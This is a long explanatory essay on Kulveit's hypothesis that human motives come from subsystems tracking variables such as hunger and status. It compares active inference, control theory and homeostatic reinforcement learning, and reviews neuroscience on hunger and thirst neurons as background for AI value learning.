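# Human values as a set of subagents that track different variables

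## What does the hypothesis say?

*Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, proposes that many human motives come from subsystems in the brain. Each subsystem keeps an estimate of one variable and an expectation that the variable will be at some desirable level. When the estimate departs from that level, the subsystem emits an error signal that creates a need to act.

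Kulveit's two examples are hunger and social status. Hunger is close to raw sensation, because signals from the gut and the blood carry information about energy stores, and little inference is needed to get from those signals to the variable. No sense organ registers social status, so a brain that tracks it has to infer it from who listens to whom, who invites whom, and what other people probably think. Kulveit remarks that this seems to take a lot of computation. The hypothesis is that the brain uses the same arrangement for both variables (an estimate, a desired level, and an error), and that the variables differ in how abstract they are.

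Kulveit wrote partly out of annoyance with the view that the mind is a unified whole that roughly maximises one utility function over states of the world. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected number. Such an agent has consistent rates of exchange between the things it wants, given what it already has. People come fairly close to this when they trade shares for money, but Kulveit observes that many people trade money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations.

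Utility functions also fail to describe some sensible preferences. *Why Subagents?*, an essay on the same theme, gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza when she has pepperoni and mushroom when she has mushroom. No utility function over toppings describes her, but she isn't necessarily exploitable, because she never trades. Kulveit suggests that utility functions may describe single subsystems better than they describe whole people, whose decisions come from the interaction between subsystems. He grants that maximising expected utility still holds as a standard for how one ought to choose, and that people approximate it when one subsystem is mostly in control.

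The argument was aimed at value learning, the attempt to infer what people value from their behaviour, answers or other evidence, so that an AI system can act on it. One prominent technique is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function, a rule that scores what happens, while the inverse version starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. This requires an assumption about how the person chooses, because the same act can come from wanting its result or from a mistake while pursuing something else. If we assume one chooser with one reward function when there are really several subsystems in dispute, the method will still return an answer, but it will represent only how the dispute came out. Kulveit adds that alignment with such a mind could mean at least four different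 things.

### Prediction and action

The hypothesis relies on two ideas from neuroscience. Both start from a world model, which is the brain's learned model of how things are and what will follow from an action. This model has to be selective because natural environments are too complex for an organism to model comprehensively (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020, *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*).

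Predictive processing is a theory of how the brain uses its world model to perceive. A high level that represents a laptop on a desk predicts shapes and edges for the level below, and so on down to the activity of single receptors. The difference between prediction and input passes back up. On the older account, information runs inward from the eye, and each stage extracts something more abstract than the last. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), Kulveit called predictive processing fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, and active inference more disputed.

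Active inference extends the scheme to action. If the brain predicts that the hand will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but the hand is empty, there is an error. The brain can remove it by revising the prediction or by having the hand pick up the cup. The computation that leads to the movement has the form of an inference about what position the muscles are most likely to be in now, given that the cup will be in the hand. Filan objected that beliefs and desires seem to differ here, because a mismatch with the world should lead us to change a belief but, in the case of a desire, to change the world. Kulveit replied that the difference lies at the edge of the nervous system. A muscle that only registered its own contraction would be a sense organ. If it also had some power to contract until it matched the prediction, it would become an organ of action, while much of the machinery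 behind it could stay the same.

For predictions to produce goals, some of them must stay fixed even when they conflict with the evidence. Kulveit's example is body temperature. Evolution has fixed the expected temperature, so a cold body cannot remove the prediction error by coming to expect cold. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) demonstrates the effect in a simulation. The simulated agent expected to move along a Lorenz attractor (a looping, chaotic path), but its environment was one where motion dies away unless something sustains it. The expectation was so precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, that the agent did not revise it. Instead, the agent moved itself along the path, and kept to the path when an outside force pushed it. With action switched off, it hovered around the resting point. The simulation included no reward.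 It shows that a fixed expectation can function as a goal in an artificial agent, but not whether brains use expectations this way.

### Three quantities called "prediction error"

A woman comes home hungry and expects to find soup in the fridge. Her energy stores are below the level her body defends. This gap between a variable's estimated level and its set point is a **control error**, and it would exist even if she saw exactly what she expected. She opens the fridge and sees no soup. The gap between what her brain expected to sense and what it sensed is a **sensory prediction error**. She then finds some leftover curry, which is better than the soup would have been. The gap between the reward she expected and the reward she received is a **reward prediction error**.

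Reinforcement learning usually computes that last quantity with the help of a value function, V(s), which estimates the total future reward to be had from a situation s. After a step from s to s′ that brings a reward r, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than the estimate, and the learner raises V(s). A value function is therefore a forecast, and can be wrong in a way that a utility function cannot: the utility function defines what counts as better.

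The three errors can easily differ. A person on the third day of a fast who expected to be ravenous, and is, has a large control error but hardly any sensory prediction error. When Kulveit writes of subsystems "signalling" prediction error, the error that motivates behaviour is a control error. Active inference deliberately merges the two by treating the set point as a prediction that does not update. In *Active inference and learning*, for instance, action, perception and learning all minimise one quantity, variational free energy, which is an upper bound on how improbable the agent's input is under its own model. But the merger is a claim of the theory, so evidence that the visual system computes sensory prediction errors is not by itself evidence that hunger is a sensory prediction error.

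### Six steps, with odds

A commenter on the post agreed with its broad conclusions but disputed the reasoning behind them. The commenter argued that inferring values from behaviour is already hard within standard expected utility theory, so predictive processing did not obviously add anything. Kulveit replied by breaking the view into six steps and giving a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) for all but one of them.

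| Step | Claim | Credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Predictive processing is right about perception | 0.95 |
| 2 | Active inference is a basic design mechanism of the brain | 0.6 |
| 3 | Limits on computation are a key ingredient, and most biases follow from them | 0.99 |
| 4 | Friston's account of goals is a complete explanation | 0.1 |
| 5 | Evolution inserted goal-directed parts into the predictive machinery | none |
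| 6 | Step 5 joins predictive processing to multi-agent theories of mind | 0.8 |

The 0.6 for active inference rests on its theoretical beauty and on vague introspective evidence, namely that people can run simulations in their heads. Kulveit's boldest prediction from active inference is that people will favour actions that prove their models right, even when those actions harm them. The commenter argued that inner simulation fits any learner that plans with a world model, including one that maximises reward. The commenter also argued that being proved right is an advantage among social animals, so a desire for it could have evolved for that reason alone.

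To separate the explanations, the commenter proposed an experiment on a non-social animal. The experimenter would give the animal false information so that it believes it is doing worse at a task than it is, then suddenly correct the information. If minimising prediction error drives the animal's behaviour, it should first move back towards the state it believed it was in, and then try to improve. The commenter noted that the result could be confounded, because an animal that learns it is ahead might simply ease off.

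Two further objections are more fundamental. The first is that theorists have extended predictive processing to action in several ways, and at least one of these reproduces expected-utility planning exactly, so no observed behaviour could favour it over the older theory. The second is that predictive processing has trouble explaining curiosity. The commenter cited Ring and Orseau's comparison of two artificial agents. The one that seeks accurate predictions ends up shutting out novelty as far as it can, while the one that seeks knowledge keeps trying new things, which looks much more human. These objections are good reasons to be tentative about step 2, but they do less damage to the idea of several competing subsystems, which does not need active inference.

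Step 4 concerns where goals come from. Friston and colleagues start from the premise that a creature must keep to a limited range of states to remain the kind of creature it is; a fish out of water has left its range. Adaptive behaviour then amounts to avoiding surprising states. The standard objection is that such a creature should find a dark room and stay there. They answer that this describes going to bed, but that the creature can't stay there indefinitely because dehydration or low blood sugar will eventually surprise it. This answer works only if dehydration already counts as surprising for that creature, an assumption that supplies the goal with little explanation. Kulveit found a near-identical passage from Friston unsatisfactory. He told Filan that, by default, an active inference system would mostly make its environment more predictable and would have no drive to do anything evolutionarily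 useful.

In Kulveit's replacement, step 5, evolution inserts goal-directed parts deep in the hierarchy of the predictive machinery, where they have no direct contact with the world. They work on abstract variables rather than on people or objects. Each is close to being an agent that optimises its own utility function, and the others are its possible competitors. At least some probably have enough computing power to model their rivals in a basic way. Kulveit calls the result an "internal game theoretical mess".

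The 0.8 in the last row is either conditional on the earlier steps, in which case the probability of the two together is about 0.48, or a judgement about the multi-agent half alone. It can't be the probability of the whole theory, because a theory that includes active inference can't be more probable than active inference itself, which is at 0.6. Kulveit argues for the multi-agent half on the grounds that it matches reports from psychotherapy and meditation, and that people sometimes seem to "defect against themselves". Such introspective reports are weak evidence about mechanism. He also concedes that a purist might describe steps 5 and 6 as competing predictive models and see nothing conceptually new in them.

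Kulveit cautioned that he had no formal training in cognitive neuroscience and that basic mistakes were entirely possible. He was more confident that his research questions were useful than that the specifics of the model were right. Even if the model was wrong, he expected humans to have some motivational system that utility functions do not naturally describe. When a reader asked for a quantitative version, he answered that one trained on human data did not seem feasible at the time. Six years later, in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), he still treated the individual mind as an agent composed of agents, and still thought that such systems lacked a good mathematical formalism.

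Kulveit wanted parts of intermediate complexity. In *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky built the mind from agents that often struck Kulveit as too simple, comparable to single logic gates. The subpersonalities of psychotherapy struck him as too complex, because they are almost complete people, and explaining a human as a committee of humans does not explain much. Kaj Sotala, whose multi-agent account of the mind draws on neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation, objects, like Kulveit, to treating a person as a unified agent. Sotala's *Sequence introduction* calls the unified agent a leaky abstraction, a simplification that works until the details it hides begin to matter.

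### Three claims that can fail separately

The modest claim in Kulveit's hypothesis is that a person's actions come from several motives. This could be true even if none of those motives tracked a variable, since a bundle of habits, each with its own trigger, would also give a person's actions several sources.

To show that a motive tracks a variable, researchers would have to find an estimate of the variable, a set point, and an error that shrinks as the variable approaches the set point. The claim can hold for some motives and not others, so finding such a loop for thirst wouldn't show that there is one for social status.

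Kulveit goes further in step 5 and treats each subsystem as an agent that pursues a goal and adapts its means to it. A thermostat also tracks a variable, but few people would say it has rivals or strategies. Sotala allows that the "parts" of a person may be passive, different sets of beliefs that a single system consults in turn. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) treats agency as having several dimensions, each more or less developed. On that view, a subsystem for hunger and a subsystem for status need not be agents to the same extent.

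## How could tracking a variable produce a motive?

A subsystem that only estimated an animal's hunger would not make the animal eat. Something has to turn the gap between the estimate and the set point into action. In control theory, this gap, called the error, drives action directly. Active inference treats the set point as a prediction and action as a way to make the prediction come true. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, changes in the error are converted into reward, and the animal learns from the reward what to do. Kulveit drew on active inference, but the other two mechanisms can supply most of what his hypothesis needs.

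### The control loop

When blood glucose falls below its optimum, the body converts stored glycogen into glucose until the shortfall disappears. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) uses this example to contrast control with stimulus and response. A sugary meal disturbs a variable that the body holds steady, and the body does whatever offsets the disturbance.

The control engineer William Powers argued that behaviour works the same way, except that the loop runs through the outside world. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, describes the loop in four steps:

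1. A sensor turns some state of the environment into a signal, f.
2. A comparator subtracts f from a reference signal, r, which is the set point. The remainder is the error, e = r − f.
3. An output function turns e into action.
4. The action changes the environment, together with whatever else is acting on it, and this changes f.

The action has to shrink the error, though not necessarily to zero. Engineers call this negative feedback. Suppose a room would be at 10 degrees without heating, the set point is 20, and a heater warms the room by 9 degrees for every degree of error. The room settles at 19, because an error of 1 degree produces the 9 degrees of heating needed to keep it there. If it gets colder outside and the unheated room would be at 0, the heated room settles at 18. A loop like this has a small error for as long as the disturbance lasts, and a motive could likewise stay active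 for years in someone whose life looks settled.

Powers also gives a test for whether someone is controlling a variable. A soldier stands at attention with one arm hanging straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram would lift a limp arm to about 30 degrees, so if the arm moves by only 1 degree, the soldier must be holding it in place. The soldier is then ordered to point at a passing helicopter. His arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it drifts upwards and sideways as the helicopter approaches. The loop that holds the arm does not oppose this drift, because a second loop, which keeps the arm aimed at the helicopter, is moving the first loop's set point.

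Perceptual control theory is based on a hierarchy of control loops, in which a higher loop acts by setting goals for the loops below it. Mansell and Carey give the example of a tennis player who wants to win. The loop for winning sets lower goals, such as keeping the ball in court and hitting it away from the opponent, and loops further down control the arm. A loop that tracks something as remote from the muscles as winning can therefore move the body without specifying any movements. But each loop has access only to its own input signal, as Powers emphasises. A false signal of winning would therefore satisfy the top loop as well as a true one.

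The highest loops have no loop above them to supply their set points, so these must come from another source. Powers assumed that genes fix the set points for certain physiological states, including those behind hunger and sex. When these states deviate from their set points, the nervous system reorganises its connections by trial and error, at a rate roughly proportional to the deviation. New loops that happen to reduce the deviation tend to last. A person could acquire a loop for other people's approval in this way, without any gene that specifies approval, though whether social variables have set points is a separate question.

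Tracking tasks provide some of the clearest evidence for control loops. In the tasks described by Mansell and Carey, who favour the theory, a participant uses a joystick to hold a cursor in place while a computer pushes it at random. The joystick's movements hardly correlate with the cursor's position but correlate strongly with the computer's disturbance, because the participant is cancelling it out. This is difficult to explain if behaviour is a response to what the participant sees. But controlling a cursor is very different from having the long-lasting motives in Kulveit's hypothesis. The hierarchy also needs its own evidence, and *Exploring the Hierarchy* (Marken, 2021) distinguishes two lines of research on it. One tests whether the loops are nested as Powers proposed, and the other tests which kinds of variable each level controls.

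### A prediction that evidence cannot revise

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, disputed the reasoning in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* in a comment, and Kulveit explained the model to him in stages. Kulveit started with layers of models that only predict the world, then added active inference, so that the same machinery also generates action. Next he added some "special priors", such as a prediction that one is not hungry. Finally, he let these priors interact, which brings them into conflict, and at that point they are the subagents of the hypothesis.

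Such a prior is special because evidence cannot revise it. A brain that works by prediction weighs each prediction against the evidence according to how precise it takes each to be. For example, it might predict that the body's energy stores are 100% full while signals from the body indicate 60%. If the brain trusts both equally, it revises its prediction to 80% without any eating. If it treats the prediction as 99 times as precise as the signals, it revises the prediction only to 99.6%, so closing the gap requires eating.

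A brain that settles on 99.6 has in effect concluded that it isn't hungry, but an animal needs to know that it is hungry to plan a meal. Demski raised a related problem in a later exchange. He imagined freezing some of the predictions in a network, which would leave a world model stuck with certain beliefs and nothing in it that would plan to make them true. Predictive networks learn by correcting each prediction for the moment it was about, which doesn't train any part of the network to arrange the world so that later predictions succeed. Demski thought that some other part would have to act as a reinforcement learner, trained on the frozen part's error.

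Another participant tentatively suggested a partial solution. A brain that expects someone to start singing "Happy Birthday" is implicitly predicting the next thirty seconds as well as the next moment. If the brain stores long sequences like this, its corrections might favour actions that make a whole sequence come true. The simulated agent of Friston and colleagues kept to its expected path, but that doesn't settle the matter. The agent could reduce its error by moving at once, whereas a hungry person may have to go to work, get paid and visit a shop before eating.

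### Reward as a fall in drive

Reinforcement learning is designed for learning long sequences of action. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) argue that classical feedback models don't make clear how a correction such as "go eat" becomes a strategy for an uncertain world. Reinforcement learning can explain the strategy, but it takes the reward as given. They propose deriving the reward from the body's deficits.

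Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the levels of the variables that the body regulates, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be their set points. The drive is the overall distance from the set points:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

To compute it, raise each deficit to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. If an outcome changes the variables by K, its reward is the fall in drive that it brings about:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

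Suppose both exponents are 2, and an animal has a deficit of 4 in food and 3 in water. Its drive is √(16 + 9) = 5. A meal that removes the whole food deficit leaves a drive of 3, so the meal is worth 2. If the animal had not been thirsty, the same meal would have taken the drive from 4 to 0 and been worth 4.

A subsystem that monitored only food could not compute this reward, because the value of the meal depends on every need at once. The formula therefore suits one pooled signal better than a set of independent subsystems. But this depends on the exponents, as the same meal shows:

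| Exponents | Meal's reward with thirst | Meal's reward without thirst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n = 2, m = 2 | 2 | 4 |
| n = 2, m = 1 | 16 | 16 |
| n = 4, m = 2 | 9.4 | 16 |

When m is 1, there is no root to take, so the needs add up and thirst doesn't affect what food is worth. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. With n above m, a mouthful of food is worth more to a hungrier animal, whereas in the first row it is worth the same at any level of hunger if food is the only need. With m above 1, one need lowers the reward for satisfying another. In support, Keramati and Gutkin cite findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

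These findings show that needs compete, but the competition could also happen later, when the animal chooses what to do, without affecting each subsystem's own signal. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged animal to forage for two nutrients. Apart from small penalties for posture and effort, its reward was proportional to the fall in the squared distance from the set point, as in the second row of the table. Each nutrient's contribution to the reward did not depend on the level of the other. The animal still learned to manage both, and with different simulated metabolisms it reproduced three patterns of compromise that biologists have found in animals on unbalanced diets. Adding up separate errors was enough to produce coordinated behaviour in this case.

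If reward is defined as a fall in drive, the total reward depends only on where the animal starts and ends. The animal in the first example earns 2 and then 3 if it eats before drinking, and 1 and then 4 if it drinks first, so the total is 5 either way. If it valued immediate and later rewards equally, it would have no reason to hurry or to avoid a dangerous detour. But if it discounts the second reward by a tenth, eating first is worth 4.7 and drinking first 4.6, so it deals with the larger deficit first. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, for paths that end at the set point, as long as the animal discounts the future, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps discounted deviations smallest.

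The learner can also act before there is any error. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, each day after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. A loop that responds only to errors could not have responded to the cue, because there was no error yet. A learner can discover that warming up in advance prevents a larger deviation later.

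Reward in this model depends on an estimate of what an outcome will do for the body, and the estimate can be wrong. In another experiment, thirsty animals could work a key to get water, which went to the mouth in one group and straight into the stomach in the other. Only the animals that got water by mouth came to use the key regularly, although both routes satisfied thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain estimates the benefit from what the mouth senses and computes the reward from that estimate. This would explain why animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories.

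One model represents very palatable food by adding a bonus T to the reward. If the drive is the square of a single deficit and each portion supplies an amount K, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), or as making the animal underestimate its stores by that amount. An animal that wants more food would therefore behave identically to one that misjudges how much it has, which makes it hard to infer values from behaviour.

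The theory covers only rewards that have an underlying regulatory system. Keramati and Gutkin say it doesn't yet cover cases such as social rewards and novelty. It therefore doesn't yet explain social status, one of Kulveit's two examples.

### One planner, rewarded by a committee

If there are many subsystems, something has to determine how much influence each has. Demski asked how this could work without making the whole mind shortsighted. If subsystems gained influence by being in charge when a reward arrives, one with a good long-term plan would lose influence to those that pursue quick rewards, much as short terms of office discourage politicians from long-term policy.

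Kulveit answered that he had in mind a different arrangement, in which the predictive machinery does all the modelling, weighing up and choosing of actions. The subsystems read off features that mattered in evolution, such as hunger, and insert error signals, both for the present state and for the futures that the planner is considering. For example, when someone considering working through the evening imagines being at her desk at ten o'clock, the hunger subsystem registers a large deficit in that imagined scene, and the plan becomes less attractive before she has missed a meal. Kulveit described this as one planning process that a committee "rewards".

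This answers Demski's worry about shortsightedness, because the subsystems no longer need plans of their own. It also doesn't depend on active inference. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their learner that predicts how each course of action will change its internal state, and values the action by the expected fall in drive. If separate subsystems supply the terms of that calculation, the result is close to Kulveit's committee, though Kulveit gave no rule for how the planner combines the terms. The subsystems here only score plans, while in the fifth step of Kulveit's argument some of them also model their rivals.

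### The dispute over active inference

Demski objected that at least one version of active inference reproduces expected-utility planning exactly. This could happen if the agent's prior expectation gives each outcome a probability proportional to e^U, where U is any utility function over outcomes. The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, which here equals a constant minus U, so minimising expected surprise leads to exactly the same choices as maximising expected utility.

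Keramati and Gutkin do the same by setting the probability of a bodily state proportional to e^(−D), which makes surprise equal to drive, again up to a constant. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) builds on their model, and in it choosing and learning can also both be read as minimising surprise. If the theories translate into each other this easily, then in Demski's view the choice between them is mostly a matter of taste.

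Demski then offered Kulveit two possibilities. If active inference makes bold predictions about human biases and observation confirms them, the theory's difficulty with goals might reflect something about people, who are not perfectly goal-directed either. If instead there are many ways to extend predictive processing to action and nobody knows which is right, the difficulty counts against the theory. Kulveit placed himself somewhere between the two. He had already compared free energy to the variational principles of physics, where everything depends on the quantity one chooses to minimise. The comparison concedes a good deal to Demski, since it means that the special priors have to explain behaviour.

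Kulveit also argued that predictive processing shows how a brain could approximate Bayesian reasoning with purely local computations, and that it accounts for experiences such as the feeling of searching for a missing word. These arguments support predictive processing as a theory of perception, which Demski's objection does not dispute.

Curiosity was the other main point of dispute. Engineers who build reinforcement learners often add a reward for reaching unpredictable states because it helps the system learn, and Demski expected evolution to have done something similar. He also warned that habits are weak evidence of a drive towards familiarity. Someone who eats the same few dishes every week may simply have found out what she likes, and any competent learner will look as if it prefers the familiar once it knows its surroundings. The version of the theory in *Active inference and learning*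 can produce curious behaviour, because it includes an exploratory component that favours actions that resolve uncertainty. But it also adds to the number of versions, which was Demski's first complaint.

### Are all values prediction errors?

In 2019 Gordon Worley, who also writes on AI alignment, argued that all human values come down to minimising prediction error, a stronger thesis than Kulveit's. On this view the brain is a hierarchy of control systems, each of which predicts its own input. Good and bad feelings signal how well the predictions matched the input, and everything people value derives from these signals. Worley hoped that grounding values in the brain would leave alignment researchers with less to infer from behaviour. Worley's evidence was the theory's simplicity, Buddhist psychology and personal experience of meditation, in which every sensation seems to come with a positive,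 negative or neutral tone.

Demski accepted the description of the experience but doubted that it supported the theory. People can report only what reaches conscious speech, so even if every small circuit in the brain were a controller, we should not expect to feel each one's success or failure.

A reader objected to the word "prediction". A model of the future is a prediction if I adjust it to fit the world, but an intention if I adjust the world to fit it. A control system that can only change the world to match its "prediction" is therefore not predicting anything in the ordinary sense. Demski added that predictions and intentions affect planning differently. Someone who predicts that a friend will bring the tent leaves her own at home, whereas someone who only wants the friend to bring it will phone to check. Evolution also didn't select set points for accuracy. Many animals get far less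 sex than their set point calls for, and that set point evolved because it helped their ancestors reproduce.

Worley largely conceded this point, agreed to speak of set points, and acknowledged that the theory increasingly looked like one of generic homeostatic control. This changes the thesis from values being prediction errors to values being control errors, so it is no longer linked to the evidence for predictive processing.

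Curiosity remained hard to explain. Worley suggested that one control system monitors how much error the others report and causes restlessness when there is too little. Demski replied that this system would have to outweigh all the others, since each works to avoid error. He thought it more likely that people enjoy making progress in understanding. This would explain why television static, which is unpredictable but contains nothing to learn, is dull, while music that sets up patterns and then breaks them holds our attention. He offered this as only one aspect of human values.

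### What remains without active inference

The core of Kulveit's hypothesis requires an estimate, a set point, an error, and some way for the error to lead to action. Control theory provides all four, and reinforcement learning adds the ability to find long sequences of actions that reduce an error and to act before the error occurs. The idea of a committee of subagents still works too, because a planner can use error signals about imagined futures whether or not it works by minimising surprise. Curiosity is easier to explain if the mind is a stack of control systems, because one system can keep predictions accurate while others regulate blood sugar, company or variety, and they need not all minimise the same quantity.

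Explaining motives with control loops instead of active inference mainly gives up the claim that beliefs and goals are the same kind of thing. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit uses that claim to argue that value learning can hardly separate the two. His example is a person whose model of the world strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who may then act to bring them about because this keeps prediction error low. In a control loop, expected failure is a large error, so the person should try harder, or give up if nothing seems to help, but should not steer towards the failure. Self-defeating behaviour of this kind would therefore be some evidence for active inference, if researchers could rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a wish to be proved right in front of others.

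A weaker version of the entanglement holds on all three accounts. A person who wants respect can pursue it only through her beliefs about who respects her. If those beliefs are badly wrong, her actions will be poor evidence of what she wants.

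## Does the brain keep separate error signals for hunger and thirst?

Hunger and thirst should be the easiest cases for Kulveit's hypothesis. Both variables are close to sensation, and an animal can be short of food without being short of water. If researchers could not find separate error signals for these two needs, they would have little reason to expect one for social status.

The brain might keep separate control errors for food and water without separate reward prediction errors. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learner, for example, had a deficit for each need but combined them into a single reward.

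### Hunger neurons respond before the meal

AgRP neurons, named after a protein they produce, are a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. They become more active when a mouse goes without food. Activating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and silencing or destroying them makes mice stop eating. Biologists used to think these neurons responded mainly to hormones and nutrients in the blood. If so, their activity should decline gradually as the mouse digests its meal.

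Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, checked this in awake mice. They gave the neurons a protein that glows when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. When a mouse that had fasted overnight received a pellet of chow, the signal fell by 37%, mostly in under half a minute. On average, 96% of the drop came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had almost no effect.

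Noticing the pellet didn't raise the mouse's energy stores, so the neurons can't be tracking only the present deficit. Chen and colleagues infer that the activity anticipates the meal's effect. As this predicts, the activity climbed back when the experimenters took the chow away after two minutes, though over minutes instead of seconds. Peanut butter that the mice could see and smell but not reach produced a smaller drop than peanut butter they could eat. The smell alone produced a slight dip that was gone within eight minutes.

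The formula s − (h + k) captures most of this, where s is the set point, h is the present level of energy stores, and k is the amount the animal expects to take in. The neurons seem to follow this formula rather than s − h, the current deficit. A mouse with a deficit of 10 that expects a pellet to supply 6 would have an error of 4 as soon as it saw the pellet. If the pellet disappeared, k would return to 0 and the error to 10.

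The results with well-fed mice are harder to interpret. Their hunger neurons did not respond to chow, but peanut butter still reduced the neurons' activity by 24%. Perhaps a well-fed mouse expects to eat peanut butter but not chow. But peanut butter is both rich in energy and appealing to mice, so the drop could reflect its appeal rather than a forecast of energy stores.

The hunger neurons' firing still depends on the present deficit. Mandelblat-Cerf, Ramesh and colleagues (2015), in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, recorded the firing of single neurons in mice. Mice eat mostly at night, so their deficit grows over the day. The hunger neurons fired about five times as fast in the afternoon as in the morning (7.6 against 1.4 spikes per second). In food-restricted mice, firing dropped when food became available but stayed above the level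 in sated mice. Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues suggest that the drop ends the search for food, while the remaining activity keeps the animal eating.

It is still unclear how hunger neurons can make a mouse eat when they become less active just before a meal and stay that way while it eats. Chen and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that the activity is unpleasant and mice learn from experience that it returns if they find food and don't eat it. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) supports the claim that the activity is unpleasant. Mice avoided activation of their hunger neurons and came to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing them. But *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) attributes the eating to positive reinforcement, where an animal repeats an action because something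 good follows, not because something bad stops. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019) proposes that the neurons send out a long-lasting signal that keeps promoting eating after they become less active.

This dispute bears on how a control error could motivate an animal. The error might be a discomfort that the animal acts to end, or it might make food more attractive. The second possibility is close to what this literature calls a drive weight, a number that multiplies the value of food according to how hungry the animal is.

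Other groups of cells also respond to food before a meal, but these reduce eating. *Leptin-activated hypothalamic BNC2 neurons acutely suppress food intake* (2024) describes neurons that became active in fasted mice within seconds of the arrival of chow, before the mice ate any. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) describes another group, which responds to food odours. The single "hunger subsystem" in Kulveit's hypothesis is therefore a simplification. Several groups of cells help regulate eating, and it isn't obvious whether to count them as one subsystem or several.

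### Thirst has its own loop

The neurons that drive drinking are in the subfornical organ, a small structure that monitors the blood. In *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) recorded these neurons in mice that had gone without water overnight. Activity began to fall at the first lick, and the mice stopped drinking when it was back at baseline. Five minutes after they got access to water, their blood was still as concentrated as before, so these neurons also respond to a forecast of how drinking will change the blood.

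The forecast is based on different evidence, however. The thirst neurons did not respond to the sight of water, to cues that the mice had learned to associate with water, or to several hundred licks at an empty bottle. Something about liquid in the mouth seems necessary, although cold metal in the mouth also reduced the neurons' activity, which may be why sucking ice relieves thirst. Very salty water, which dehydrates the animal, lowered the activity at first, but the drop reversed after about a minute.

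When Zimmerman and colleagues silenced the thirst neurons, dehydrated mice stopped drinking, but fasted mice ate as much as before. So hunger and thirst have different neurons with different inputs, and at least the thirst neurons affect drinking without affecting eating. The thirst neurons also fit the requirements for a control loop well, because their activity rises with dehydration, has a baseline that corresponds to having enough water, and drives drinking until it returns to that baseline.

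The hunger and thirst loops are connected. When hungry mice ate without access to water, their thirst neurons became more active within minutes, before the food had made their blood more concentrated. Eating therefore raises the predicted water deficit while lowering the predicted food deficit.

### One value function for each need

Separate control errors create a problem for learning. Food is more rewarding when an animal is hungrier, but an ordinary value function reflects how hungry the animal was when it received the food earlier.

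In an experiment by Robinson and Berridge, rats learned that one lever appeared just before sugar solution flowed into their mouths, and that another appeared just before an extremely salty solution, which they disliked. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a condition the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before they had tasted the salt in their new state. An ordinary reinforcement learner would keep avoiding that lever until it received some salt and got more reward than it had predicted.

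Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain the result with a model that learns about each need separately. The reward in a situation x is a weighted sum,

r(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ rᵢ(x),

where rᵢ(x) is the amount of food, water, salt and so on that the animal receives, and mᵢ is the drive weight for that need. Each need has its own value function, Vᵢ, and its own reward prediction error:

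δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

This is the ordinary formula applied to one need at a time, with x′ as the next situation. After each step, Vᵢ(x) changes by αδᵢ, where α is the learning rate. The drive weights come in only when the animal evaluates a situation:

V(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ Vᵢ(x)

Suppose a lever delivers 3 units of salt, the trial then ends, and the learning rate is 0.1. The salt estimate for the lever starts at 0, so the first error is 3 and the estimate rises to 0.3. The second error is 2.7, and the estimate rises to 0.57. Over many trials the estimate approaches 3, and the calculation is the same whether or not the animal likes salt.

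Suppose a second lever delivers 4 units of sugar, and the drive weight for sugar stays at 1. The weight for salt starts at −1, because the animal has more than enough, and rises to 2 after salt deprivation.

| Lever | Expected amount | Value before deprivation | Value after deprivation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sugar | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Salt | 3 | −1 × 3 = −3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The animal now prefers the salt lever, although neither estimate has changed. An ordinary learner would have stored only the −3 and could not recalculate, because −3 could mean three units of something mildly unpleasant or one unit of something three times as bad.

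In their simulation, Millidge and colleagues changed the salt weight from −1 to 0.5 and kept the value of juice at 1. The salt lever became attractive, but not more attractive than the juice lever. They chose 0.5 to match the rats' behaviour, so the model can reproduce the size of the change but did not predict it.

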